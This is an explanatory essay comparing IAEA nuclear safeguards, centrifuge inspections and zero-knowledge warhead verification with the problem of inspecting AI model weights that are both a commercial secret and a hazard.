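# Inspecting AI model weights that are both trade secret and hazard: the comparison with nuclear safeguards

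## How nuclear inspectors measure material without learning designs, and what model weights are

Nuclear inspectors can account for a country's uranium and plutonium without learning how its companies' equipment works. It is unclear whether anyone could inspect an AI model on similar terms, because the inspector has to examine the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, and they can also do harm.

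The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, carries out nuclear inspections as part of its safeguards, the measures it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. Under this agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that these agreements are based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153.

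Inspectors now do this work routinely and on a large scale. They covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to the IAEA. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

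### What safeguards check

The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 says safeguards aim to detect, in a timely way, the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors want to know how much material there is, what kind it is, and whether it is still where the state declared it to be, and nothing in the objective concerns how a plant works.

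The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. Because the uranium figure counts only the isotope, a stock enriched to 60% reaches it at about 42 kg of uranium. These amounts differ from critical masses because they allow for losses in conversion and manufacturing. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they go back to 1977, when an advisory group offered the agency numerical goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and said they were not requirements.

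The deadline for "timely" detection depends on the form of the material. The agency estimates that someone with all the necessary facilities ready could turn plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Starting from pure oxides would take one to three weeks, from spent reactor fuel one to three months, and from low enriched uranium three to twelve months. For high enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency cited this goal in July 2025 when it wrote to Iran that verification of the country's declared stock was overdue. Inspectors need access to measure the stock, and in June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted with grave concern that the agency had been unable to draw any safeguards conclusion about it.

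### The material balance

The main tool is material accounting, which means checking measured stocks of nuclear material against recorded stocks, receipts and shipments. Burr, Bonner and colleagues compare it with banking in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, since banks use account books as well as guards and vaults. Nuclear accounting is harder because a bank can count its notes exactly, while a plant that holds plutonium as powder, solution and scrap has to measure it, and every measurement has some error.

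The accounts cover one material balance area at a time. This is a space (a whole plant, or part of one) with boundaries chosen so that the operator can measure everything that crosses them and can also, when necessary, establish how much is inside. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring or estimating every batch on hand, and the state sends the agency an itemized list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes what goes into such a list: the type of material, its quantity, its location, its form (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any changes since the last report. The agency then compares the books with the measurements:

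MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases (mostly receipts), Y the decreases (mostly shipments) and PE the measured inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF (material unaccounted for) is the book inventory minus the amount the operator measured.

Suppose a plant starts the period with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The books then show 520 kg. The operator measures 517 kg, so MUF is 3 kg. Whether this raises an alarm depends on how well the plant can measure. Suppose the errors in all four quantities combine to a standard deviation of 2 kg. Burr and colleagues put the usual threshold at two to three standard deviations, here 4 to 6 kg, so a gap of 3 kg, or 1.5 standard deviations, does not raise an alarm. Even if nobody took anything, measurement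 error alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 13% of periods.

Someone could have taken 3 kg even if there is no alarm. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF", taking amounts small enough to hide in the measurement error, among the known ways of concealing a theft. The test should catch the loss of a significant quantity, but its power to do so falls quickly as the measurements get worse. The figures below assume normally distributed errors, as is traditional in this field, and a plant from which someone has removed 8 kg of plutonium.

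| Standard deviation of MUF | Alarm set at | Chance that the 8 kg loss sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 kg (two standard deviations) | 98% |
| 2 kg | 6 kg (three) | 84% |
| 5 kg | 10 kg (two) | 34% |
| 5 kg | 15 kg (three) | 8% |

The lower rows are not far-fetched. The IAEA expects a relative standard deviation of 0.5% when a plutonium fabrication plant closes its balance, and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 1% of 500 kg is 5 kg. A very large extraction plant, with 8,000 kg of plutonium passing through in the period, would on the same 1% have a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Looking at several periods together helps somewhat. A thief who took 3 kg in each of four periods would leave a cumulative MUF of around 12 kg, against a standard deviation of only 4 kg if the errors in each period were independent. (They are not quite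 independent, since a badly calibrated instrument tends to err in the same direction until someone recalibrates it.)

Most of this statistical difficulty disappears when the material comes in countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies. According to the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, MUF should then be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem that needs investigating, such as a bookkeeping error.

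These calculations start from the operator's own numbers, which an operator who has diverted plutonium has a reason to falsify. Inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the declared items themselves, often with portable detectors that pick up gamma rays or neutrons. They also use seals and cameras so that they don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. Checking a seal is one of the simplest tests in the system, because the inspector only has to determine whether it shows signs of tampering.

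### What the model agreement protects, and what the state must still supply

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that come to its knowledge (text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organization or person, except its own Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their safeguards duties, and then only as much as the work requires. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

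Paragraph 5 restricts what the agency may disclose. Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to read it on the state's premises. The state doesn't have to send a copy to Vienna, as long as it keeps the document available for inspectors to examine again.

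The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for this. Its *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lets a company ask that information it customarily holds in confidence not be physically transferred to the IAEA. The company must identify the document and give its reasons, and the NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can examine the document. Where the safeguards agreements allow, it can also decide that the IAEA will not see a piece of information at all.

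The rules also restrict inspectors' conduct. The state must consent to each inspector by name and may send representatives to accompany the inspectors, provided the representatives do not delay or impede the work. Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, so they must ask the operator to carry out any operation they need for a measurement. On routine inspections they have access only to the records and to "strategic points", which are locations that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance and that together should yield the necessary information.

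Inspectors do learn the general arrangement of a plant. The state must supply a description of each facility, including its purpose, nominal capacity and location, the form and flow of the nuclear material through it, and the general layout of the important equipment that uses, produces or processes that material. It must also describe the operator's procedures for measuring flows and taking inventory. Inspectors may then visit to check that the description is correct. They need this information to decide where the boundaries of each balance area should run and where to measure, because an undisclosed pipe could make every later balance worthless. Material and design are therefore only partly separated, although inspectors can usually do without the details that give the plant's owner an advantage over competitors.

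Under a minor provision in paragraph 46, the parties may, if the state requests it, establish a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. The inspector then measures what enters and leaves the step. The company can keep what happens in between confidential, provided the operator can still establish how much material is inside when it is time to close the balance.

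### Why a mass and an isotope ratio are usually enough

An inspector at a fuel factory needs to know how much uranium-235 is in a drum of uranium oxide. The inspector calculates this by multiplying the net weight of the uranium by its enrichment, which is the share of that uranium that is uranium-235.

Inspectors can often measure the second number, the enrichment, by holding a detector against the drum. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 185.7 kiloelectronvolts, and Burr and colleagues explain that under the right conditions the rate at which these arrive is directly proportional to the enrichment. The uranium must be uniform in composition and thick enough to fill the detector's view in the same way as the reference items used for calibration. The container wall must also absorb about as much radiation as the reference containers did. Under good conditions the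 random error can stay below 0.5%, although for the mass of uranium-235 in real drums the observed scatter is about 2% to 4%. A drum containing 200 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment holds 8 kg of uranium-235, roughly a tenth of the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity in low enriched uranium.

The company has given away very little. Nobody can work back from a figure of 4% enrichment to the design of the enrichment equipment or the chemistry of the fuel line, because many different processes could have filled an identical drum. The same is mostly true of the more precise laboratory methods, in which analysts dissolve a small sample and use a mass spectrometer to find the proportions of its isotopes. The result is again a short list of concentrations and ratios. The mix of isotopes in plutonium does give an analyst some idea of how the operator ran the reactor, because it depends partly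 on how long the fuel stayed inside, but this is far less information than a design would contain.

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency's technical conclusion is a statement of the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. A competitor who obtained that statement would learn almost nothing about how the plant operates.

Inspectors can measure nuclear material and largely leave the machinery alone because the danger lies in the material, while most of the secrets are in the machinery. This separation is harder to maintain at centrifuge enrichment plants, where inspectors need to go among the secret machines, and with warheads, where the way the material is arranged is also secret.

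### Model weights

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. For the physical inventory listing, Krawec suggests a list of the hardware in a data center, including its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. An inspector can count this hardware in person, which isn't possible with weights.

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and a neural network is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions. The software converts an input, such as a sentence, into numbers. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies some simple further operations. It repeats this process through many layers until it produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and,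 after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. The developer saves the weights when training ends, usually after later rounds on following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

A developer saves a model's weights as a file, or more often a set of files, consisting almost entirely of large tables that hold billions of small decimal numbers. Each table is labeled with its place in the network. The files contain no rules that a person could read and no list of what the model can do. They do not normally contain the training text either, although models can reproduce passages they have memorized. Someone who opened the files would have to run the model or analyze it at length to learn anything about its behavior.

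The size of the file is the number of weights times the storage each one takes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers often store weights less precisely, usually with little loss of quality, and at one byte each the same model takes about 405 gigabytes. The leading companies mostly do not disclose how many weights their unpublished models have, but a fair guess is that the files range from some hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

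The file can't run without inference code, a program that loads the tables and does the arithmetic in the right order. It also needs a few small companion files, such as the vocabulary that converts text into numbers. Anyone can download this code for free for models with a published design. A company that keeps its design secret may use techniques in its code that outsiders lack, though a competent engineer could infer much of the structure from the labels and dimensions of the tables.

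Running a model also requires chips with enough memory to hold the weights and carry out the computation. A common type of server has eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The largest Llama 3.1 model fits in that memory at one byte per weight, but not at two. A small company can rent such a server by the hour, but Meta used up to 16,000 of these chips for weeks to train the model.

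This difference in cost is a large part of why developers guard their weights. The file is the product of the training run, the work on the data and the failed experiments that preceded it, and anyone who copies it gets the benefit of that work for little more than the price of storage. A competitor could offer the model to its own customers, or study it and build on it.

Developers also worry about misuse. A company that offers a model only as an online service can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights and suitable computers avoids those controls, and can often undo the model's trained refusals with a little further training. Some developers have published weights anyway, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. An inspector can't leak weights that are already public, so the difficulty is with developers that keep theirs secret.

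## Nuclear inspections in which the object itself is secret

Nuclear inspectors dealt with secret objects long before anyone proposed inspecting model weights. At a centrifuge plant, the machines that enrich uranium are commercial secrets, and a government that learned how to build them would be much closer to a bomb. In a warhead, the plutonium or uranium is the hazard, and the owner most wants to hide its shape and composition. Inspecting either one takes more than material accounting.

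### Inspecting a centrifuge plant

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a narrow tube, the rotor, inside a sealed casing. The spinning drives the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so plants pipe large numbers of them together into cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

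Companies keep the materials, dimensions and bearings of their centrifuge rotors secret from competitors, and governments also want them kept secret to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its weapons.

If inspectors only had to look for missing gas, they could weigh the cylinders that enter and leave and measure the enrichment of the contents, without going near the machines. But the IAEA must detect two other activities at these plants, according to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL). An operator might bring in undeclared uranium and make undeclared product from it. Neither would appear in the books, so the material balance would still close. The operator might also enrich uranium beyond the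 declared maximum, possibly to weapons grade.

This could happen fast. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, it takes about 5,400 SWU to turn natural uranium into 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year could in principle do that in two days. If it started from its own 4% product, it would need only about 1,400 SWU, or half a day. In practice, the operator would first have to reconnect the cascades and wait for the gas to settle, which takes longer. Even so, yearly inspections by appointment would be of little use.

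Inspectors therefore needed to see the cascades. Disputes among states and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). The project itself settled the matter in the early 1980s. It brought together the countries then working on centrifuges (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany), the IAEA, and Euratom, which runs the European Community's own nuclear inspections.

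The British, Dutch and West Germans were partners in enrichment under the Treaty of Almelo, but government documents released since then show that they struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to settle the inspection procedures for the Almelo plant on their own. Walker argues that the partnership and the compromise together were worth more than anything the Dutch could have negotiated without the other two.

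That compromise was limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, at the points where gas enters and leaves. They may also ask to enter a hall without warning several times a year (4 to 12 for a plant of up to a million SWU), and the operator must let them in within two hours. That gives staff enough time to put sensitive things out of sight, but should not be enough to re-pipe a cascade.

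Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route, and they do not open a casing or look at a rotor. They compare the pipework with the design information that the state supplied, and look for new connections or for places where someone could attach a cylinder. They can apply and check seals. They can also hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check whether the gas inside is more enriched than declared. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cloths, because a laboratory can determine the enrichment of a single particle of uranium dust.

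An inspector walking through a hall still learns details such as the number of machines, the size of their casings and how the operator has grouped them. The states accepted this loss of secrecy and kept it small by limiting the visits and fixing the route. The arrangement works because the signs of misuse are in the pipes and the gas, while most of the design is inside the casings. Inspectors have used it routinely for decades at commercial plants in Europe and Japan.

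### Managed access

Limited-frequency access applies to plants that a state has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that inspections under comprehensive safeguards agreements, which concentrated on such plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments responded in the 1990s with the Model Additional Protocol, which lets the agency visit more places, including some with no nuclear material. Many of these places hold secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking.

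Article 7 of the protocol deals with this through managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let the inspectors answer their question. A state may ask for limits to stop the spread of information that would help someone make weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary and commercially sensitive information. It can tell the agency in advance where it expects to want them. It may not use them to stop inspectors from doing the work they need to do to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities.

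The article doesn't specify the limits, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own managed access rules, gives examples. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them.

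States adopt these protocols one by one. The text published by the UK government (2024) repeats the duty to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. It also requires the agency to keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum consistent with more effective safeguards.

Whether a limit on what inspectors may see is acceptable depends on what they want to know. With a sheet over a machine, they can still check whether the room contains a cylinder of uranium, but they cannot determine what the machine does.

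### Why a measurement gives the warhead away

A sheet can't protect a warhead's secrets during an inspection, because the sensitive part is what the inspector has to measure. For decades the United States and Russia avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. New START, the last of their treaties, let inspectors count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host country could cover them first. Inspectors could also use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear when the host country had declared it non-nuclear. Baker notes that most on-site inspections under the two countries' treaties involved only simple measurements of this sort.

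None of this establishes that an object in a storage bunker is a real warhead. A treaty that covered stored weapons, or required countries to dismantle them, would need a way to verify that the warheads are real. Otherwise a country could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes this danger.

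The obvious test is to record a gamma spectrum, a count of how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. Every isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the peaks in the spectrum identify the material, and their relative heights give the proportions of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The spectrum also contains information about the object's design that the host may want to keep secret. Surrounding material absorbs low-energy rays more strongly than high-energy ones, so an analyst can compare two peaks from the same isotope and estimate what lies between the plutonium and the detector. With some assumptions about shape, the analyst can also learn something about the amount of plutonium from the strength of the signal. Readings from several sides would provide some information about the shape itself. The same measurement on a drum of uranium oxide reveals almost nothing sensitive,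 because the oxide has no design to protect.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that spectra contain so much data that it is hard to prove one reveals nothing sensitive. They worry that leaked details, such as techniques for making warheads smaller, could help another country build a weapon sooner or help a rival model the host's weapons more precisely.

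The disclosure may also be illegal. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that many people argue Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibit it. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those other states to seek or receive such help. On that reading, the host could not lawfully show the spectrum to an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons.

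### Information barriers, attributes and templates

Since the 1990s the usual proposal has been an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. A detector inside a shielded housing records the full spectrum, and a computer in the same housing calculates the agreed quantities and compares them with the agreed limits.

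The two sides still have to decide what the computer should check. In an attribute test, they agree on a few properties that a warhead ought to have, and the device reports whether the object has them. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such tests from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor material from weapons programs while the material was still in classified form. The checks covered only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on the mix of isotopes, according to Glaser, Barak and Goldston in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The participants demonstrated prototype equipment and drafted a model agreement, but neither country brought such an agreement into force.

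In an attribute test, the host knows how far it can alter a warhead and still pass. Suppose the minimum is 2 kg of plutonium and the warhead contains 4 kg. The host could remove almost half of the plutonium and still pass. It could also present rough slabs of plutonium that have the right isotopes but would be useless as a weapon. A limit closer to the true value would make cheating harder but would also reveal more about that value. Vavrek and colleagues point out that the attributes have to describe real warheads and so may themselves be sensitive.

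In a template test, the device compares a detailed fingerprint of the object with that of a reference item. A cheating host would have to reproduce the whole fingerprint, and the test can distinguish one type of warhead from another. Glaser and colleagues consider template tests the better choice for deep cuts in arsenals, where every warhead matters. But the device has to handle far more sensitive data than in an attribute test, and the inspector needs a reference warhead known to be real.

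### Each side suspects the other's device

A green light is useful only if both sides trust the equipment behind it. In certification, the host checks that the device does not leak secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that the device measures what it should and has no hidden way to show green for a fake.

These needs conflict over who builds the device and who has it last before the inspection. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) report in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that people who have worked on such projects usually conclude that the host would supply the device. Certification is then fairly easy, but authentication becomes extremely difficult, because the inspector has to check the host's device in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools.

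A dishonest host could alter a chip during design, manufacture or transit. In the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), Philippe, Glaser and others describe a change to the chemical doping of transistors that nobody could reliably detect at the time, because it leaves all the visible layers of the chip unchanged. An alteration might also take effect only at a particular temperature, so the device would pass every test before the inspection. Afterwards, the host would normally refuse to let the inspector examine the device because it had just processed classified data.

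If the inspector supplied the device instead, the host would have to check it for a hidden transmitter or memory. Philippe and colleagues suggest a single-use device. The host takes custody of it in front of the inspector, runs the inspection inside a radio-proof enclosure, and commits to the results without yet announcing them. The host can then take the device apart, and releases the results once it is satisfied. One bit of output per object can leak little information, although that bit could encode the answer to a different yes-or-no question from the one the parties agreed on.

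Random choice also makes tampering easier to catch. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies *n* copies of an instrument, and the host picks all but two to destroy and examine. The two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. An inspector who had tampered with exactly two copies would succeed only if both survived, which has a probability of 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. With 10 copies that is 1 in 45, and with 20 copies it is 1 in 190. This assumes that the host would recognize a tampered copy after taking it apart, which is difficult with a modern chip.

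The United Kingdom and Norway jointly built an information barrier and tested it in exercises. Philippe, Glaser and others accept that this work shows strong barriers are possible, but they doubt that a barrier with electronics could convince two governments that really distrust each other.

### The zero-knowledge warhead protocol

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft Research, proposed a method that does not need the barrier, because no device ever records the sensitive measurement. They presented the idea at a conference in 2012 and published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2014. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

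The Princeton group explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups, each containing X marbles, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing X. Out of his sight, she puts 100 − X marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If he finds 100 in both, he has evidence that the cups matched, but he has learned nothing about X because the total would be 100 whatever X was.

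In the warhead inspection, bubbles take the place of the marbles. A bubble detector is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, it can turn into a bubble large enough to see, which stays in the gel to be counted later. The tube contains no electronics to tamper with. The host can also preload the tube by exposing it to neutrons beforehand, so that it already contains bubbles when the inspection starts.

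Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. The two sides first agree on the total number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood in the neutron beam. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to measure. The host, who knows the warhead, works out how many bubbles each detector should gain and privately preloads it with the difference between that number and the agreed total. For every position the host offers a pair of detectors, and the inspector chooses which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. The beam then adds bubbles to the preloaded detectors. If the two objects are alike, every detector ends near the agreed total.

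*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives 5,000 as the total bubble count in the simulations for the *Nature* article. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add about 1,800 bubbles to the detector at one position. The host preloads that detector with about 3,200, bringing the total to about 5,000. Counts of random events like these follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here about 71. If the host instead presents a hoax that blocks fewer neutrons and so adds 2,300 bubbles, the total is 5,500, which is about seven standard deviations too high to be explained by chance.

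The host might try to prepare a special preload of 2,700 for the hoax. This works only if the inspector happens to put that detector behind the hoax:

| Object in the beam | Preload | Bubbles added | Total | Distance from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | None |
| Hoax | 3,200 | 2,300 | 5,500 | 7 standard deviations above |
| Hoax, with the preload made for it | 2,700 | 2,300 | 5,000 | None |
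| Genuine warhead, with the preload made for the hoax | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,500 | 7 standard deviations below |

With one reference warhead and one test item, a host that submits a fake has an even chance of going undetected. Over five independent rounds, that chance falls to 1 in 32. It also falls if the inspector tests many items together. With 25 items and a reference, a host that includes a single fake goes undetected only if the inspector happens to give the fake the one matching preload out of 26, so Philippe and colleagues put the chance of catching it at 96%.

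The preload must be random. If the host put exactly 3,200 bubbles into every detector, the totals would still average 5,000, but all the scatter would come from the 1,800 bubbles that the warhead added, and the standard deviation would be 42 instead of 71. An inspector who collected many totals could calculate their variance, which would be about 1,800, the number the host was trying to hide. Two hundred readings at the same position would be enough to estimate it to within about 10%. A preload drawn from its own independent Poisson distribution prevents this, because the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. The variance is then 3,200 plus 1,800, or 5,000, and would be the same for any other split of that total.

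### What the inspector has to take on trust

A match shows that two objects are alike, but both could be fakes. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, went through the protocol in a tabletop exercise in September 2014. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the exercise. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues) gives the panel's objection to relying on matches alone, which was that all the items the host declared could be identical empty containers.

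Inspectors need evidence other than the measurement to trust that the reference warhead is real. The usual proposal is for an inspector to visit a randomly chosen launch site unannounced and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to keep fakes on them. Both sides must then keep the chosen warhead sealed and under watch, and it must be present whenever inspectors test another item. Vavrek and colleagues call the problem of establishing this trust an open question, because a complete answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

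The Sandia panel was also concerned about failed tests. The protocol protects the host only if the object matches and the equipment works. If the warhead sits slightly out of line, its edges show up as bands of too many and too few bubbles. If the beam never comes on, the detectors show the bare preload, which is the negative image of the warhead. Small, repeated errors could leak the same information slowly over many inspections, even if each result looked like a pass. The risk of a leak makes it hard to demonstrate that the system would reject a fake, since a convincing rejection could expose part of the preload.

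Some of these problems have remedies. The inspector could shuffle the detectors before counting so that nobody knows which bubble count belongs to which position, although the panel was not sure that the spread of the counts would then be harmless. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors on film that no one develops right away. The host checks the detectors in private and, if nothing has gone wrong, releases them to the inspector, who compares them with the photographs to check that the host hasn't changed them. But a host that is allowed to withhold results could also withhold unfavorable ones, which would make the inspector's random choice less useful.

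### Tests on stand-in warheads

The first results came from computer simulations in which Glaser and colleagues replaced the 7.75 kg of tungsten in a test object with lead. At 1,000 bubbles per detector, 60 to 65 detectors would miss the swap less than 1% of the time, if the parties accepted that 5% of genuine items would fail at first and need a second test. Smaller changes are much harder to find. In simulations by Philippe, Glaser and others, a 95% chance of detecting a swap of only 7% of the tungsten needed about 32,000 bubbles per detector, though these simulations left out extra detectors at the sides.

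The Princeton group tested the method on real objects in 2016, using cubes of aluminum and steel, seven detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. With matching cubes, the counts varied around the total about as much as chance would predict. Of four wrong arrangements, three were unmistakable. In the fourth, one aluminum cube replaced a steel one, and the result was one that chance would produce in about one of every 77 tests with matching cubes, so an inspector would have wanted to repeat the measurement. The experiment covered one angle and one neutron energy, and it used no nuclear material. Fast neutrons are also poor at telling isotopes apart, so a host might substitute a cheaper grade of plutonium. To address this, Glaser and Goldston had already used slower neutrons in a 2015 simulation to distinguish a sphere of weapons-grade plutonium from one with less plutonium-239.

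Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent high-energy photons through a stand-in warhead and onto a foil containing the same isotopes. Each isotope absorbs photons at a few very narrow energies and re-emits them, so the more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the fewer photons are left for the uranium in the foil to absorb and re-emit. The detectors measure only photons from the foil. The host keeps the foil's thickness secret, so the inspector can compare one object with another but cannot work out the warhead's contents from the measurement.

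The stand-ins were plates of depleted uranium, and the hoaxes had lead in place of some or all of the uranium. Hoaxes with all the uranium replaced differed from the reference by 8 to 11 standard deviations, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine item, measured again the next day, differed by 1.7, below the alarm level of 3. Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes of interest give weaker signals, so the same equipment would need several orders of magnitude longer. The group estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could measure a warhead in 15 minutes to 5 hours per angle, depending on the design.

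Unlike the bubble protocol, the MIT method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum, although the foil has scrambled it. Several peaks might give the inspector enough equations to solve for the warhead's contents. To prevent this, the group proposes that the host place plates of warhead material in front of the warhead, with a thickness unknown to the inspector. The inspector could then calculate at most an upper limit on the amount of material in the warhead.

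Kowitt and colleagues combined a secret foil with a new kind of information barrier in 2026. They fired pulses of neutrons at their targets and used each neutron's arrival time to determine its energy, since slower neutrons arrive later. Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each roughly a centimeter in size, and has no chip that runs software. An inspector can X-ray the parts or take them apart, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The circuit counts neutrons in two short time windows and discards the rest. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons at the energies covered by one window, while neither isotope in the test strongly absorbs those covered by the other, so the ratio of the two counts shows how much uranium-235 is in the neutrons' path.

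The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. This was an easy case because the enriched target was a foil 0.7 mm thick and the two materials were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The result uses only data from the two days when the neutron source was stable. The group has not yet tried plutonium or a hoax with the right isotopes in the wrong shape, and has not worked out how the two sides would certify the parts.

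All of the warhead measurements described here have been made only in trials, whereas access to centrifuge halls and managed access are part of agreements in force. Weapons laboratories would have to assess any method on real designs before a government accepted it, which university researchers cannot do themselves. There is also currently no treaty that would use such a method. New START expired in February 2026, and Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

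## What changes when the secret, the hazard and the evidence are one file

Safeguards inspectors at a fuel factory can measure the uranium without examining the machines. There are four reasons to doubt that anyone could inspect AI models this way. First, whoever copies a model's weights gets both the developer's secret and the dangerous capability. Second, copying leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no loss. Third, an inspector can't determine how dangerous a model is from a measurement as simple as mass, and has to run the model or study it closely. Fourth, running it can itself create a danger. If all four are correct, anyone able to determine how dangerous a model is could also leak or misuse it.

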